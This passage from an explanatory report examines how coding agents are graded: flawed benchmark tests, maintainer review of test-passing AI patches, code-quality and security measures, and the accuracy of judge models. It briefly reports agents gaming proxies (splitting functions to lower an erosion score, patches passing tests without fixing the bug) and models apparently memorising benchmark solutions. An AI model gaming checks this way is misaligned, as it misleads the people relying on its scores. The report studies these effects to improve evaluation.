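- underspecified prompts, which leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a solver could not reasonably infer
- low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass
- misleading prompts, which point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers named these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Both percentages could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

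Models can still pass some of the "broken" tasks. If 30% of tasks had been unsolvable, no model could have scored 80.3%. Some flawed tasks accept incomplete work, and on others a model can guess or remember what the tests require. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the full set and puts the unsolvable share at 15–24%. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the tasks for over-strict tests, but the researchers had no known good tasks from this benchmark to measure false alarms. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already stopped using SWE-bench Pro in its index of coding agents in mid-June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

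Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, went on to repair the benchmark. They changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, for a total of 480 out of 731:

| Main defect | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading software or test environment | 247 | False rejection |
| Tests require something the instructions do not state | 141 | False rejection |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 34 | False acceptance |
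| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 22 | Task too easy |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | False rejection |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

The 66% total is not a rate of wrong verdicts, because for 223 tasks the only specific change was to grading files, and many of those changes were preventive. In several projects, for example, the grading software ran tests for the entire code base, which could exhaust the machine's memory, so the researchers restricted it to the relevant part.

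Each repair had to make the grading fair while keeping the task difficult. One instruction told agents to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". The engineers added a sentence saying that the program should remove the ".app" ending. They discarded a task if its test depended on how the reference patch was written, because explaining that would reveal the solution. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference patch, wrote a solution from each rewritten instruction, and the researchers kept the revision only if that solution passed.

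The engineers discarded tasks with low test coverage rather than writing new tests for them. One discarded task asked for a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but its tests checked only how the cache handled errors, so a cache that never stored or retrieved anything would have passed.

### How much a task should reveal

Telling the solver which names the tests require prevents some false rejections, but it can also give away part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines how much information is enough and proposes revealing only the new names that the solution and tests share, along with each one's location and inputs.

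One SWE-bench Pro task requires a function that selects a language setting for Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The short hint gives the function's name, file and inputs. The full hint is thirteen times as long and also specifies which command to run, which settings to prefer and which error to raise. Those details may help an agent pass, but they also leave it less to work out for itself.

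The paper compared different selections of names on 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 tasks when only the shared names were revealed, an average of 1.2 per task. It solved between 92 and 95 with broader selections, the largest of which averaged 17.2 names per task. With one attempt per task, differences of that size could be due to chance.

A missing name does not always mean the task was unfair, because the instructions may have specified it. In *FeatureArc*, 44.1% of the names missing from agents' submissions appeared in the current instructions, and another 30.5% in instructions from an earlier stage.

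Adding tests carries the opposite risk of rejecting reasonable solutions. *TestJack* (2026) wrote additional tests for existing benchmarks and found that 29 of 113 tasks in one of them, DeepSWE, had at least one requirement that the prompt did not state and that most otherwise successful models skipped. In one task, a display should follow new text only if it is already at the end, but the prompt does not define what "following the end" means when automatic scrolling is off. The official tests avoid that case. Tests that covered it would reject one of two reasonable interpretations, so *TestJack* does not treat failing such tests as evidence that a solution is wrong.

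*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark covering less common programming languages, includes repairs to tests that were too lenient and to tests that were too strict. One task asked for a change throughout a large code base, but its tests checked only a few of the affected places and accepted an incomplete patch. Broader tests now reject that patch. Another task's tests required data in a form that the instructions did not specify. Once the tests no longer required that form, three previously written patches passed unchanged.

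### Scores and rankings

Grading errors affect an AI system's score and its rank differently. Let t be the share of tasks that a system really solves, r the share of its correct patches that the tests reject, and a the share of its wrong patches that they accept. Its measured score is then:

s = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

If System X solves 80% of tasks and System Y solves 60%, tests that reject 25% of correct solutions (r = 0.25) and accept 10% of incorrect ones (a = 0.1) give X a score of 62% and Y a score of 49%. Both scores are too low, and the gap has narrowed from 20 points to 13, but X is still ahead. When two systems share the same error rates, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − a, so their order stays the same as long as r and a add up to less than 1.

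The order can change if the error rates differ between X and Y. If Y's solutions happen to match every detail that the over-strict tests require, its r falls to 0 and its score rises to 64%, ahead of X.

Memorised solutions can create this kind of difference. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its researchers considered almost impossible. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) asked models to name the faulty file from the bug report alone. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. In Huang and colleagues' kernel study, Gemini 3 Pro's patches matched the developers' fixes for 16.7% of bugs fixed before its training data ended and 13.6% of those fixed later. The average share of crashes it stopped also fell, from 78% to 73%. The older and newer bugs were similar in patch size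 and mostly came from the same parts of the kernel, but other differences could account for some of the decline.

Flawed tests distort absolute scores. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as a solution, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. False acceptances raise scores, so they can partly offset false rejections and leave a plausible total with many wrong verdicts. Absolute scores matter when people use them to decide what a system can do. OpenAI, for example, says its benchmark results inform decisions about safety and model releases.

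Flawed tasks also make up a growing share of the remaining failures as systems improve. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 5% of the tasks that at least nine in ten top submissions solved, and 85% of those that none solved. Models can therefore appear to have reached their limit on a benchmark when many of the remaining failures come from faulty tests. On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of tasks.

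Rankings are more reliable between systems whose scores are far apart. The eleven systems that Dan and colleagues tested score from 87.2% to 99.4% on the repaired benchmark. When the top scores on a leaderboard are close, a few faulty tasks can decide the order. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 tasks, and that six more entries were within 14 tasks of them. Under the loosened tests, some submissions would gain 27 more solutions than others, nearly twice that margin, and 28 of the top 30 would change rank, by as many as ten places. The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* change the rank of all 30. Neither reordering is necessarily correct, since loosened tests can accept wrong patches and stricter ones can reject good ones. But a 14-task lead is only 2.8 percentage points, and a single system's score can vary by that much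 between runs.

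## What passing the tests does not show about quality

Even a test suite that measured correctness perfectly would leave most of a program's quality unmeasured, because it checks only the program's results. A correct median function that sorts the list by hand in forty lines of nested loops, with variables named `a1` to `a9`, passes just as the three-line Program A does.

### Properties outside a functional suite

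Maintainers consider several things besides whether a change works. Ordinary functional tests check none of these, but other tools can check parts of them. For example, a linter scans source code for violations of fixed rules without running it.

| Property | What a tool can check | What the tool leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Formatting, line length, depth of nesting | Whether names and structure make sense to a reader |
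| Fit with the project's conventions | A linter with the project's own settings | Unwritten habits, such as reusing an existing helper function |
| Size of the change | Number of lines and files changed | Whether each change was necessary |
| Security | Known attacks, run against the program | Attacks nobody thought to try |
| Ease of later change | Complexity and duplication, or a new requirement added to the code | Requirements nobody has tried yet |

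Checking security is most like ordinary testing, because a test can attack the running program and see whether the attack succeeds. Measures of readability and complexity are only proxies, and developers don't always act on them. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the AI-written refactoring changes it studied, many of which introduced new linter warnings.

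A proxy also becomes less reliable once a system is optimised for it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code. Some techniques produced fixes that passed an automatic analyser's checks but did not satisfy human reviewers. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality beyond the one their technique targeted, so side effects mostly went unnoticed. Catching what the tools miss requires a reader, either a person or a judge model that shares developers' taste.

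### Asking the maintainers

For a March 2026 study, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers, who decide what code enters a project, to review AI-written patches that had passed the tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

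The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes and gave a main reason. They did not have the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any, and it removed leftover debugging files, both of which favoured the AI systems.

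The maintainers in METR's study were not told who had written each patch. Blind review matters because developers hold AI-written code to a different standard. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed the automatic checks. For refactoring, 146 respondents were less willing if an AI had written the change and 21 were more willing. The blinding in METR's study was imperfect, since a maintainer could recognise an AI's habits or remember a human patch already in the project.

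METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected, without a review. To check that assumption, maintainers looked at 31 failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. But the sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit found many over-strict tests in the same benchmark. If maintainers would have accepted some of the failed patches, METR's figures overstate the gap between the tests' standard and the maintainers'.

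### Dividing by 68%

Some rejections reflect a strict reviewer rather than a poor patch. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 reference patches, which were human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted about 68% of them.

METR divides each result by the corresponding result for human patches. Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so if they accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The human patches all pass the tests, so test scores are divided by 1 and don't change.

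The average gap between the test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and 24.2 after it. Those two figures are enough to work out the averages behind them. With T for the share of patches that pass the tests and M for the share that maintainers accept, T − M = 34.9 and T − M/0.68 = 24.2, which gives:

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
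|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 22.7% | 33.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 34.9 | 24.2 |

The division assumes that an AI-written patch as good as the human one would also have faced a 32% chance of rejection. That is reasonable, but the rate comes from only 47 patches, so the usual margin of error is about 13 points either way. If the true acceptance rate for human patches were 55%, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would be about 30. The gap is substantial at either end of that range, but METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

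Much of the maintainers' strictness was about finishing touches. On average, they rated the reference patches, including those they rejected, as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way there. The unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points.

The gap also varied by project. After adjustment, it was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The study had only one or two maintainers per project, so its results cannot separate a project's standards from an individual maintainer's.

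### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers chose between three main reasons for requesting changes:

- the patch did not fix the problem or had bugs
- it broke other code
- its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

Only the last reason concerns quality as this section uses the term. If a patch doesn't fix the bug or breaks something else, the tests wrongly accepted it, and better tests could in principle have caught it. The 24.2 points therefore reflect both the benchmark's low test coverage and its lack of any check on quality, so untidy code accounts for only part of them.

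The reasons patches were rejected changed from model to model, and a test score would have shown only some of these changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had few additional patches accepted, although many of its failures moved from failing the tests to being rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

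METR also used both standards to estimate a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These numbers are uncertain because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length.

### How far the result reaches

The study compares a single attempt by an AI system with human patches that had usually gone through rounds of comments and revision. METR says the study does not show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also several generations old. Cognition's FrontierCode is one attempt to study the same question in later models.

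Weak evidence suggests that the adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score. The difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so the acceptance rate may have risen as fast as the test score, or faster.

An earlier, smaller study found an even wider gap under stricter conditions. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' own tests. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one did not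 implement the core function correctly. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the code. The changes were also much larger than in the 2026 study, with the human versions averaging over 500 lines, compared with about 17.

### Code that has to keep changing

Most benchmarks end when the patch passes, but real projects keep getting new requirements. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and has to extend the code it wrote before, without any memory of writing it. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add two more languages, then searching by code structure, then automatic fixes, then three further languages. An agent that hard-coded Python into every function at the start will have a lot to rewrite.

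Hidden tests check each version through its external behaviour only, so the agent is free to organise the code as it likes. Two further measures track quality. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. *Erosion* is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every branch. Each function gets a weight:

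weight = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight of all functions that comes from functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 12 and 36 lines, and two functions that each have a CC of 4 and 16 lines. The first weighs 12 × √36 = 72 and the others weigh 4 × √16 = 16 each, so erosion is 72/104, or about 0.69.

That is close to the average of 0.68 that Orlanski and colleagues found for AI agents. The average for 473 open-source Python projects was 0.34. Verbosity averaged 0.44 for the agents and 0.19 for the projects. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the projects' histories. The agents also accumulated it about five times as fast per step, although a checkpoint, which adds a whole feature, differs in size from a typical human change. None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end, and the best, GPT-5.5,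 fully solved 14.8% of checkpoints. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program still passes the tests from all earlier ones.

Newer models have raised that figure only slightly. These are some of the current results on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's leaderboard:

| Model and effort setting | Checkpoints fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
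| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |

GPT-6 Astra's code is now less verbose than the average human project, but the code in all five entries is still more eroded than that average. Test results and quality measures also don't always improve together. With more effort, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote much less eroded code but solved slightly fewer checkpoints.

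Erosion is itself only a proxy, and an agent can lower it easily. In the example above, splitting the large function into two with CCs of 7 and 6 would reduce erosion from 0.69 to zero while leaving every branch in place. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) saw this happen in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, where they measured an agent's code after each change and sent back a list of functions that were too complex. This almost eliminated erosion on SlopCodeBench for all four models they tested. For three of the models, they then merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, and only 8–18% of the improvement remained. Some of the simplification was real, since total branching in those models' code fell by 14–21%.

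The simpler code did not pass more hidden tests. When agents received feedback on both complexity and test coverage, the share of hidden tests passed fell by an average of 1.7 points, which could be chance or a small real loss. Chapados and colleagues expect the benefits to appear in larger programs that change for longer. Nobody has shown that on a benchmark, so the practical harm of a high erosion score remains unproven.

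### Code that works and is unsafe

Security is easier to measure, because the same program can be tested for both functionality and resistance to attacks. *BaxBench* (2025) was an early example, with 392 tasks for web backends, the part of an application that runs on a server. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to existing projects with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests. A human developer had once implemented each feature with a security flaw, which the project later fixed. The requests describe the features without mentioning the risk.

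Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the open-source agent software SWE-agent, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. Nearly four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. One task, from Django, was to write a function that checks a password. The agent's version gave the right answers, which is all a functional test checks. But it returned immediately if an account had no usable password, so an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

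Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, found a similar gap with newer models. Its 450 tasks are based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The functional tests must pass on both the vulnerable and the repaired version of the original code, while the security tests must fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one. Six models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, passed both suites on 25.1% of tasks.

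In one case, Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports data files. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it read uploaded files with a library setting that lets a file specify which code to load.

These results are meaningful only if the security tests run the program. Many of the tests Wu and colleagues started with searched the source code for particular text, so a submission could sometimes pass by adding the right comment. Security experts rewrote these tests as real attacks. The researchers also pasted the lines of each repair into the vulnerable program as comments and confirmed that the program still failed the tests.

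These security tests enforce requirements that the task never states, which is also the objection to over-strict tests. The objection is weak for common flaws. Any competent developer should stop an uploaded file from overwriting the rest of the system, and an attack-based test accepts any defence that works. Zhao and colleagues also had people check their security tests and rewrite those that depended on one particular repair. The objection is stronger where safety depends on a policy that only the project's owner knows, such as which data a response may reveal. In the newer benchmark, the six models handled 34.3% of memory-safety tasks correctly and securely, but only 0.7% of tasks about exposing information. Some of that difference may come from requirements missing from the instructions.

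### Would better instructions or a round of review close the gap?

METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems it found. For security, there is good evidence that asking helps. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained 16 and 17 points. How often these three models' code worked changed little. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained only 1.1 points. More than half of every model's solutions still failed at least one of the two test suites. Success rates stayed lowest on tasks about exposing information and on tasks where an attacker can make a server contact an address the attacker chooses.

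Security instructions helped older models less and reduced their share of working solutions more. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid, its share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. Existing code can also make security instructions less effective. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that a general request for secure code helped when agents wrote a backend from scratch, but every agent wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure.

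Training may work better than prompting. *SecureVibe* (2026) describes training agents to plan for security risks and test for them. The training made their code more secure and also raised their functional score on SusVibes by 13.6 points, so improving security does not have to reduce functionality.

Telling agents to write maintainable code has mixed results. Orlanski and colleagues gave agents a list of wasteful habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, but the share of checkpoints it fully solved dropped from 14.8% to 9.2%. For two of the three models tested, code quality started higher but still declined from checkpoint to checkpoint.

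A second AI system could review the first one's work, but using the extra computing time for more attempts might achieve as much. Kadam compared techniques at equal budgets with a simple baseline in which a model makes several attempts and an automatic ranker picks one. On measures the ranker did not optimise, this baseline matched or beat a reviewer agent, planning and quality prompts in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. In a separate test of 66 published techniques on one model, 51 improved on a single attempt, but only one clearly beat picking the best of several. Someone who compares a reviewed patch only with a first attempt may therefore credit the review with an improvement that more attempts would also have produced.

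Neither METR study sent patches back for a second attempt, so nobody knows how many the same maintainers would then have accepted. In the 2025 study, METR staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes per patch to make the test-passing patches ready to merge, about a third of the time the original developers took to do a whole task. That estimate is based on only four patches, and the staff who made it did not maintain the projects.

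## How a judge model grades code, and how often it is right

A judge model has to predict from the text of a program what a test would find by running it, and its accuracy depends heavily on the kind of code it is grading. Current models rarely accept short functions that are faulty, but in one recent study they accepted between 45% and 78% of the faulty patches to a large project.

### Pointwise, pairwise and rubric grading

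A judge's prompt combines the programming task, the code to grade and an instruction specifying what to return. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, write this as J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q). Here p is the task, r is the program or programs, q is the instruction, ⊕ joins them into one prompt, and J is the judgment. The forms of grading differ in what goes into the prompt and what comes back:

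| Form | The judge receives | The judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The task and one program | A verdict or score, such as yes or no, or 1 to 5 |
| Pairwise | The task and two programs | The better of the two |
| Rubric | The task, one program and a list of criteria | A yes or no for each criterion |

Pointwise grading is the most direct way to judge whether a program works. Under one of the prompts that Crupi and colleagues tested, the judge must give a 1 if the function does what its description requires and a 0 if it does not, along with a rationale. Finer scales, such as the one in *DevBench*, are common for judging quality. *DevBench* uses pointwise grading partly because the order of answers cannot affect a judge that is shown only one at a time.

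In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks a winner even if both programs are wrong, so the verdict can be used to choose between candidates but not to decide whether to accept one. Seeing both programs together does make small differences easier to spot. Jiang and colleagues compared pairwise judging with separate scoring on pairs with one correct and one faulty program. When judges scored each program separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied. The model QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs and the faulty one higher in 7%, and gave both the same score in 47%. Splitting the ties evenly would give it an accuracy of 69%, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together.

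Rubric grading breaks the question into parts. In the version that Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, describe, each criterion i has a weight wᵢ of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). The judge sees the criteria but not their weights. It returns sᵢ = 1 if the code meets criterion i and sᵢ = 0 if it does not, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

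score = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ

Here is an invented rubric for the median problem. Program A is the terse, correct solution, and Program B is the well-documented one that fails on lists of even length.

| Criterion | Weight | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the two middle values of an even-length list | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the middle value of an odd-length list | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the caller's list unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
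| Score | | 6/6 = 1.0 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Program B fails the essential criterion but still gets half marks because it meets the others. Turning this score into a pass or fail requires either choosing a pass mark or requiring programs to meet every essential criterion. The score can also be wrong because the judge misreads the code, which could give Program B a 1.0, or because the rubric omits a requirement or includes one that isn't in the task. If the rubric had no criterion about even-length lists, a judge that made no mistakes would give both programs full marks.

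### Early judges on short programs

Crupi and colleagues tested eight models on 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and some by the same eight models. They first removed problems whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, made many errors of both kinds:

| Language | Faulty functions accepted | Correct functions rejected |
|---|---|---|
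| Java | 50% | 28% |
| Python | 35% | 54% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between GPT-4-turbo and the tests was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. The model also rejected about 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed their tests, compared with 28% of correct Java functions overall.

The researchers read a sample of the errors from all eight judges. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge missed a bug. In another 32% it missed a dependency on another part of the project, and in 27% the task description was ambiguous. The most common cause of false rejection, at 33%, was hallucination, in which the judge flagged statements that were not in the function or reported something as missing when it was there.

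CodeJudgeBench, which Jiang and colleagues released in July 2025, shows how much reasoning helps. It has 5,352 pairs based on programming-contest problems, covering three tasks: writing a program, repairing one, and predicting the right output for a test. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other is not. The 26 judges saw every pair twice, with the order reversed, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are some of the results for writing programs:

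| Judge | Reasons at length first | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 98.9% | 90.0% | 62.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 98.6% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 93.5% | 78.1% | 47.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 72.6% | 61.8% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Self-Taught-70B | No | 72.1% | 60.6% | 42.9% | 57.4% |

Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons before answering, clearly beat Self-Taught-70B, which is almost nine times its size and which Meta trained specifically as a judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on repairs (84.9%) and slightly worse on test outputs (79.5%).

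Jiang and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how many of the strongest judges got a pair right. "Hard" pairs are therefore those that judges tend to get wrong, which explains how a judge can score below 50% on them. The overall figures avoid this circularity, but reversing the order of the answers still changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. In the published version of the paper, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add that variable names and misleading comments also affect verdicts.

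### When the judge has to explain itself

It seems natural that asking a judge for reasons would make it more careful. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that it mainly made judges stricter. They took more than 700 short Python tasks from HumanEval, MBPP (a set of basic programming problems) and QuixBugs (small algorithms with known bugs), and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each. Five models judged every program under three prompts:

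1. Answer yes or no to whether the code meets the requirement.
2. Answer yes or no, then explain briefly.
3. Answer yes or no. If the answer is no, explain why and supply a corrected program.

On HumanEval, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of correct programs under the first prompt, 58.5% under the second and 73.2% under the third. The longer prompts reduced its false acceptances from 2.4% to zero but greatly increased its total errors. Other models changed less. Gemini 2.0 Flash's false rejection rate rose from 25.6% to 34.1%, and Mistral Small rejected slightly fewer correct programs when it only had to explain.

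All three prompts ask for the verdict first. A model like GPT-4o does not reason before it answers, so writing the explanation cannot have changed its verdict. The request for an explanation or a fix must have affected the verdict, perhaps by suggesting that the code contained an error.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that judge models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48% of them, the judge claimed an error in the logic, often without an example that would show it. In another 14%, the judge invented a requirement. In 13%, it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as using < in place of ≤, and in 12% it misread the task. Few judges gave style or readability as the reason, but that does not rule out style bias, since a judge can be influenced by something it never mentions.

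### Correcting the answer key

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six current models from six companies, mostly small, inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Farrag also checked the programs' labels and found that many were wrong.

The released MBPP tests defined assertions, which compare a function's result with the expected one, but never ran them. So every function that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 tasks, so one mislabelled program could count against a judge several times. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs did not compile, usually because of bad indentation, which the prompt told judges to ignore.

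Farrag ran all the programs against the strongest public tests, removed those whose results contradicted their labels, and added Java translations of HumanEval. This audit left 424 programs labeled correct and 612 labeled buggy. Farrag then searched for inputs that would make the supposedly correct programs fail, concentrating on programs that judges had rejected, and found defects in 79 that had survived the audit. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. For an input of 7, the "correct" program returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not a multiple of 7. The benchmark therefore counted a judge as wrong for correctly rejecting this program.

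The table shows false rejection rates for the original study and the replication under successively better labels:

| Judges | Programs and labels | Bare verdict | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models | As released | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models | As released | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models | After the audit, with Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models | After individual checks for defects | 3.7% | 5.9% |

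The top two rows use the same programs and scoring, so the difference between them comes from the newer models and other changes in the set-up. Most of the remaining fall comes from correcting the labels. False acceptance was low throughout, and with the final labels it was 1.0% for a bare verdict and 0.8% with an explanation and fix.

Jin and Chen's effect therefore remains, but it is much smaller. All six models rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain and repair, and the average increase with the final labels was 2.2 percentage points.

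The bottom row is the optimistic end of the range, because a search that concentrates on programs the judges rejected mostly finds cases where the judges were right and can miss defects in programs they accepted. Farrag therefore treats the audited figures as the main result. The final labels also class as defective 29 programs that fail only at numeric limits, for example when a number grows too large for a Java integer. If those programs count as correct, the false rejection rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

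### One hundred submissions

The practical effect of these error rates depends on how many submissions are faulty. Suppose 100 short programs arrive and 10 have bugs. The rates from the bottom row of the table give:

| Out of 100 submissions, 10 of them buggy | Bare verdict | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 90 × 0.037 = 3.3 | 90 × 0.059 = 5.3 |
| Buggy programs rejected | 10 × 0.990 = 9.9 | 10 × 0.992 = 9.9 |
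| Share of rejections that are mistaken | 25% | 35% |
| Proposed fixes that pass the tests | None requested | 9.2 |

A judge that rejects only 3.7% of correct programs is still wrong in a quarter of its rejections, because there are nine correct programs for every buggy one. With the longer prompt, 35% of rejections are wrong, but this share would fall to 12% if 30 of the 100 programs had bugs. With the audited labels and 10 buggy programs, the share would be 59%.

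The longer prompt leads to two extra false rejections, but it also gives developers an explanation and a proposed fix. When judges correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the task's tests, or 85.1% on the strictest test suites. A second model checked the explanations and judged that 99.5% of them identified the planted bug. Fixes for programs that were already correct are riskier. With the audited labels, 17.5% of those failed the tests or did not run. The short prompt is better for an automated pipeline that uses only the yes-or-no verdict.

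The choice of model matters more than the choice of prompt. When asked for only a verdict, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of the programs that the audited labels marked as correct, and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. Some of GPT-6 Luna's rejections may have been justified, since those labels still counted the 79 defective programs as correct. Larger models seem to reject fewer correct programs. When asked for an explanation and a fix, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

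Results vary similarly on RTLReview-Bench (Mahmud, 2026), a benchmark of matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Simulation confirmed the labels. Farrag reports that the twelve current models tested rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. Current judges of short, self-contained code therefore mostly err by being too strict, whereas GPT-4-turbo also often accepted faulty functions.

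### Telling the judge what happened when the code ran

A judge might reject fewer correct programs if its prompt included the results of running them. Farrag tested this by running each program on the examples from its task description and adding the results to the prompt. For each example, the prompt gave the program's output, the expected output and whether they matched.

The benefit was small. With the audited labels, false rejection fell by 1.5 percentage points and false acceptance by 0.5. With the final labels, false rejection fell by 0.4 points, which could be chance. The benefit was probably small because the examples in a task description cover ordinary cases, while judges tend to reject programs over unusual ones. For example, a median function that handles the list 3, 1, 2 may still fail on an empty list.

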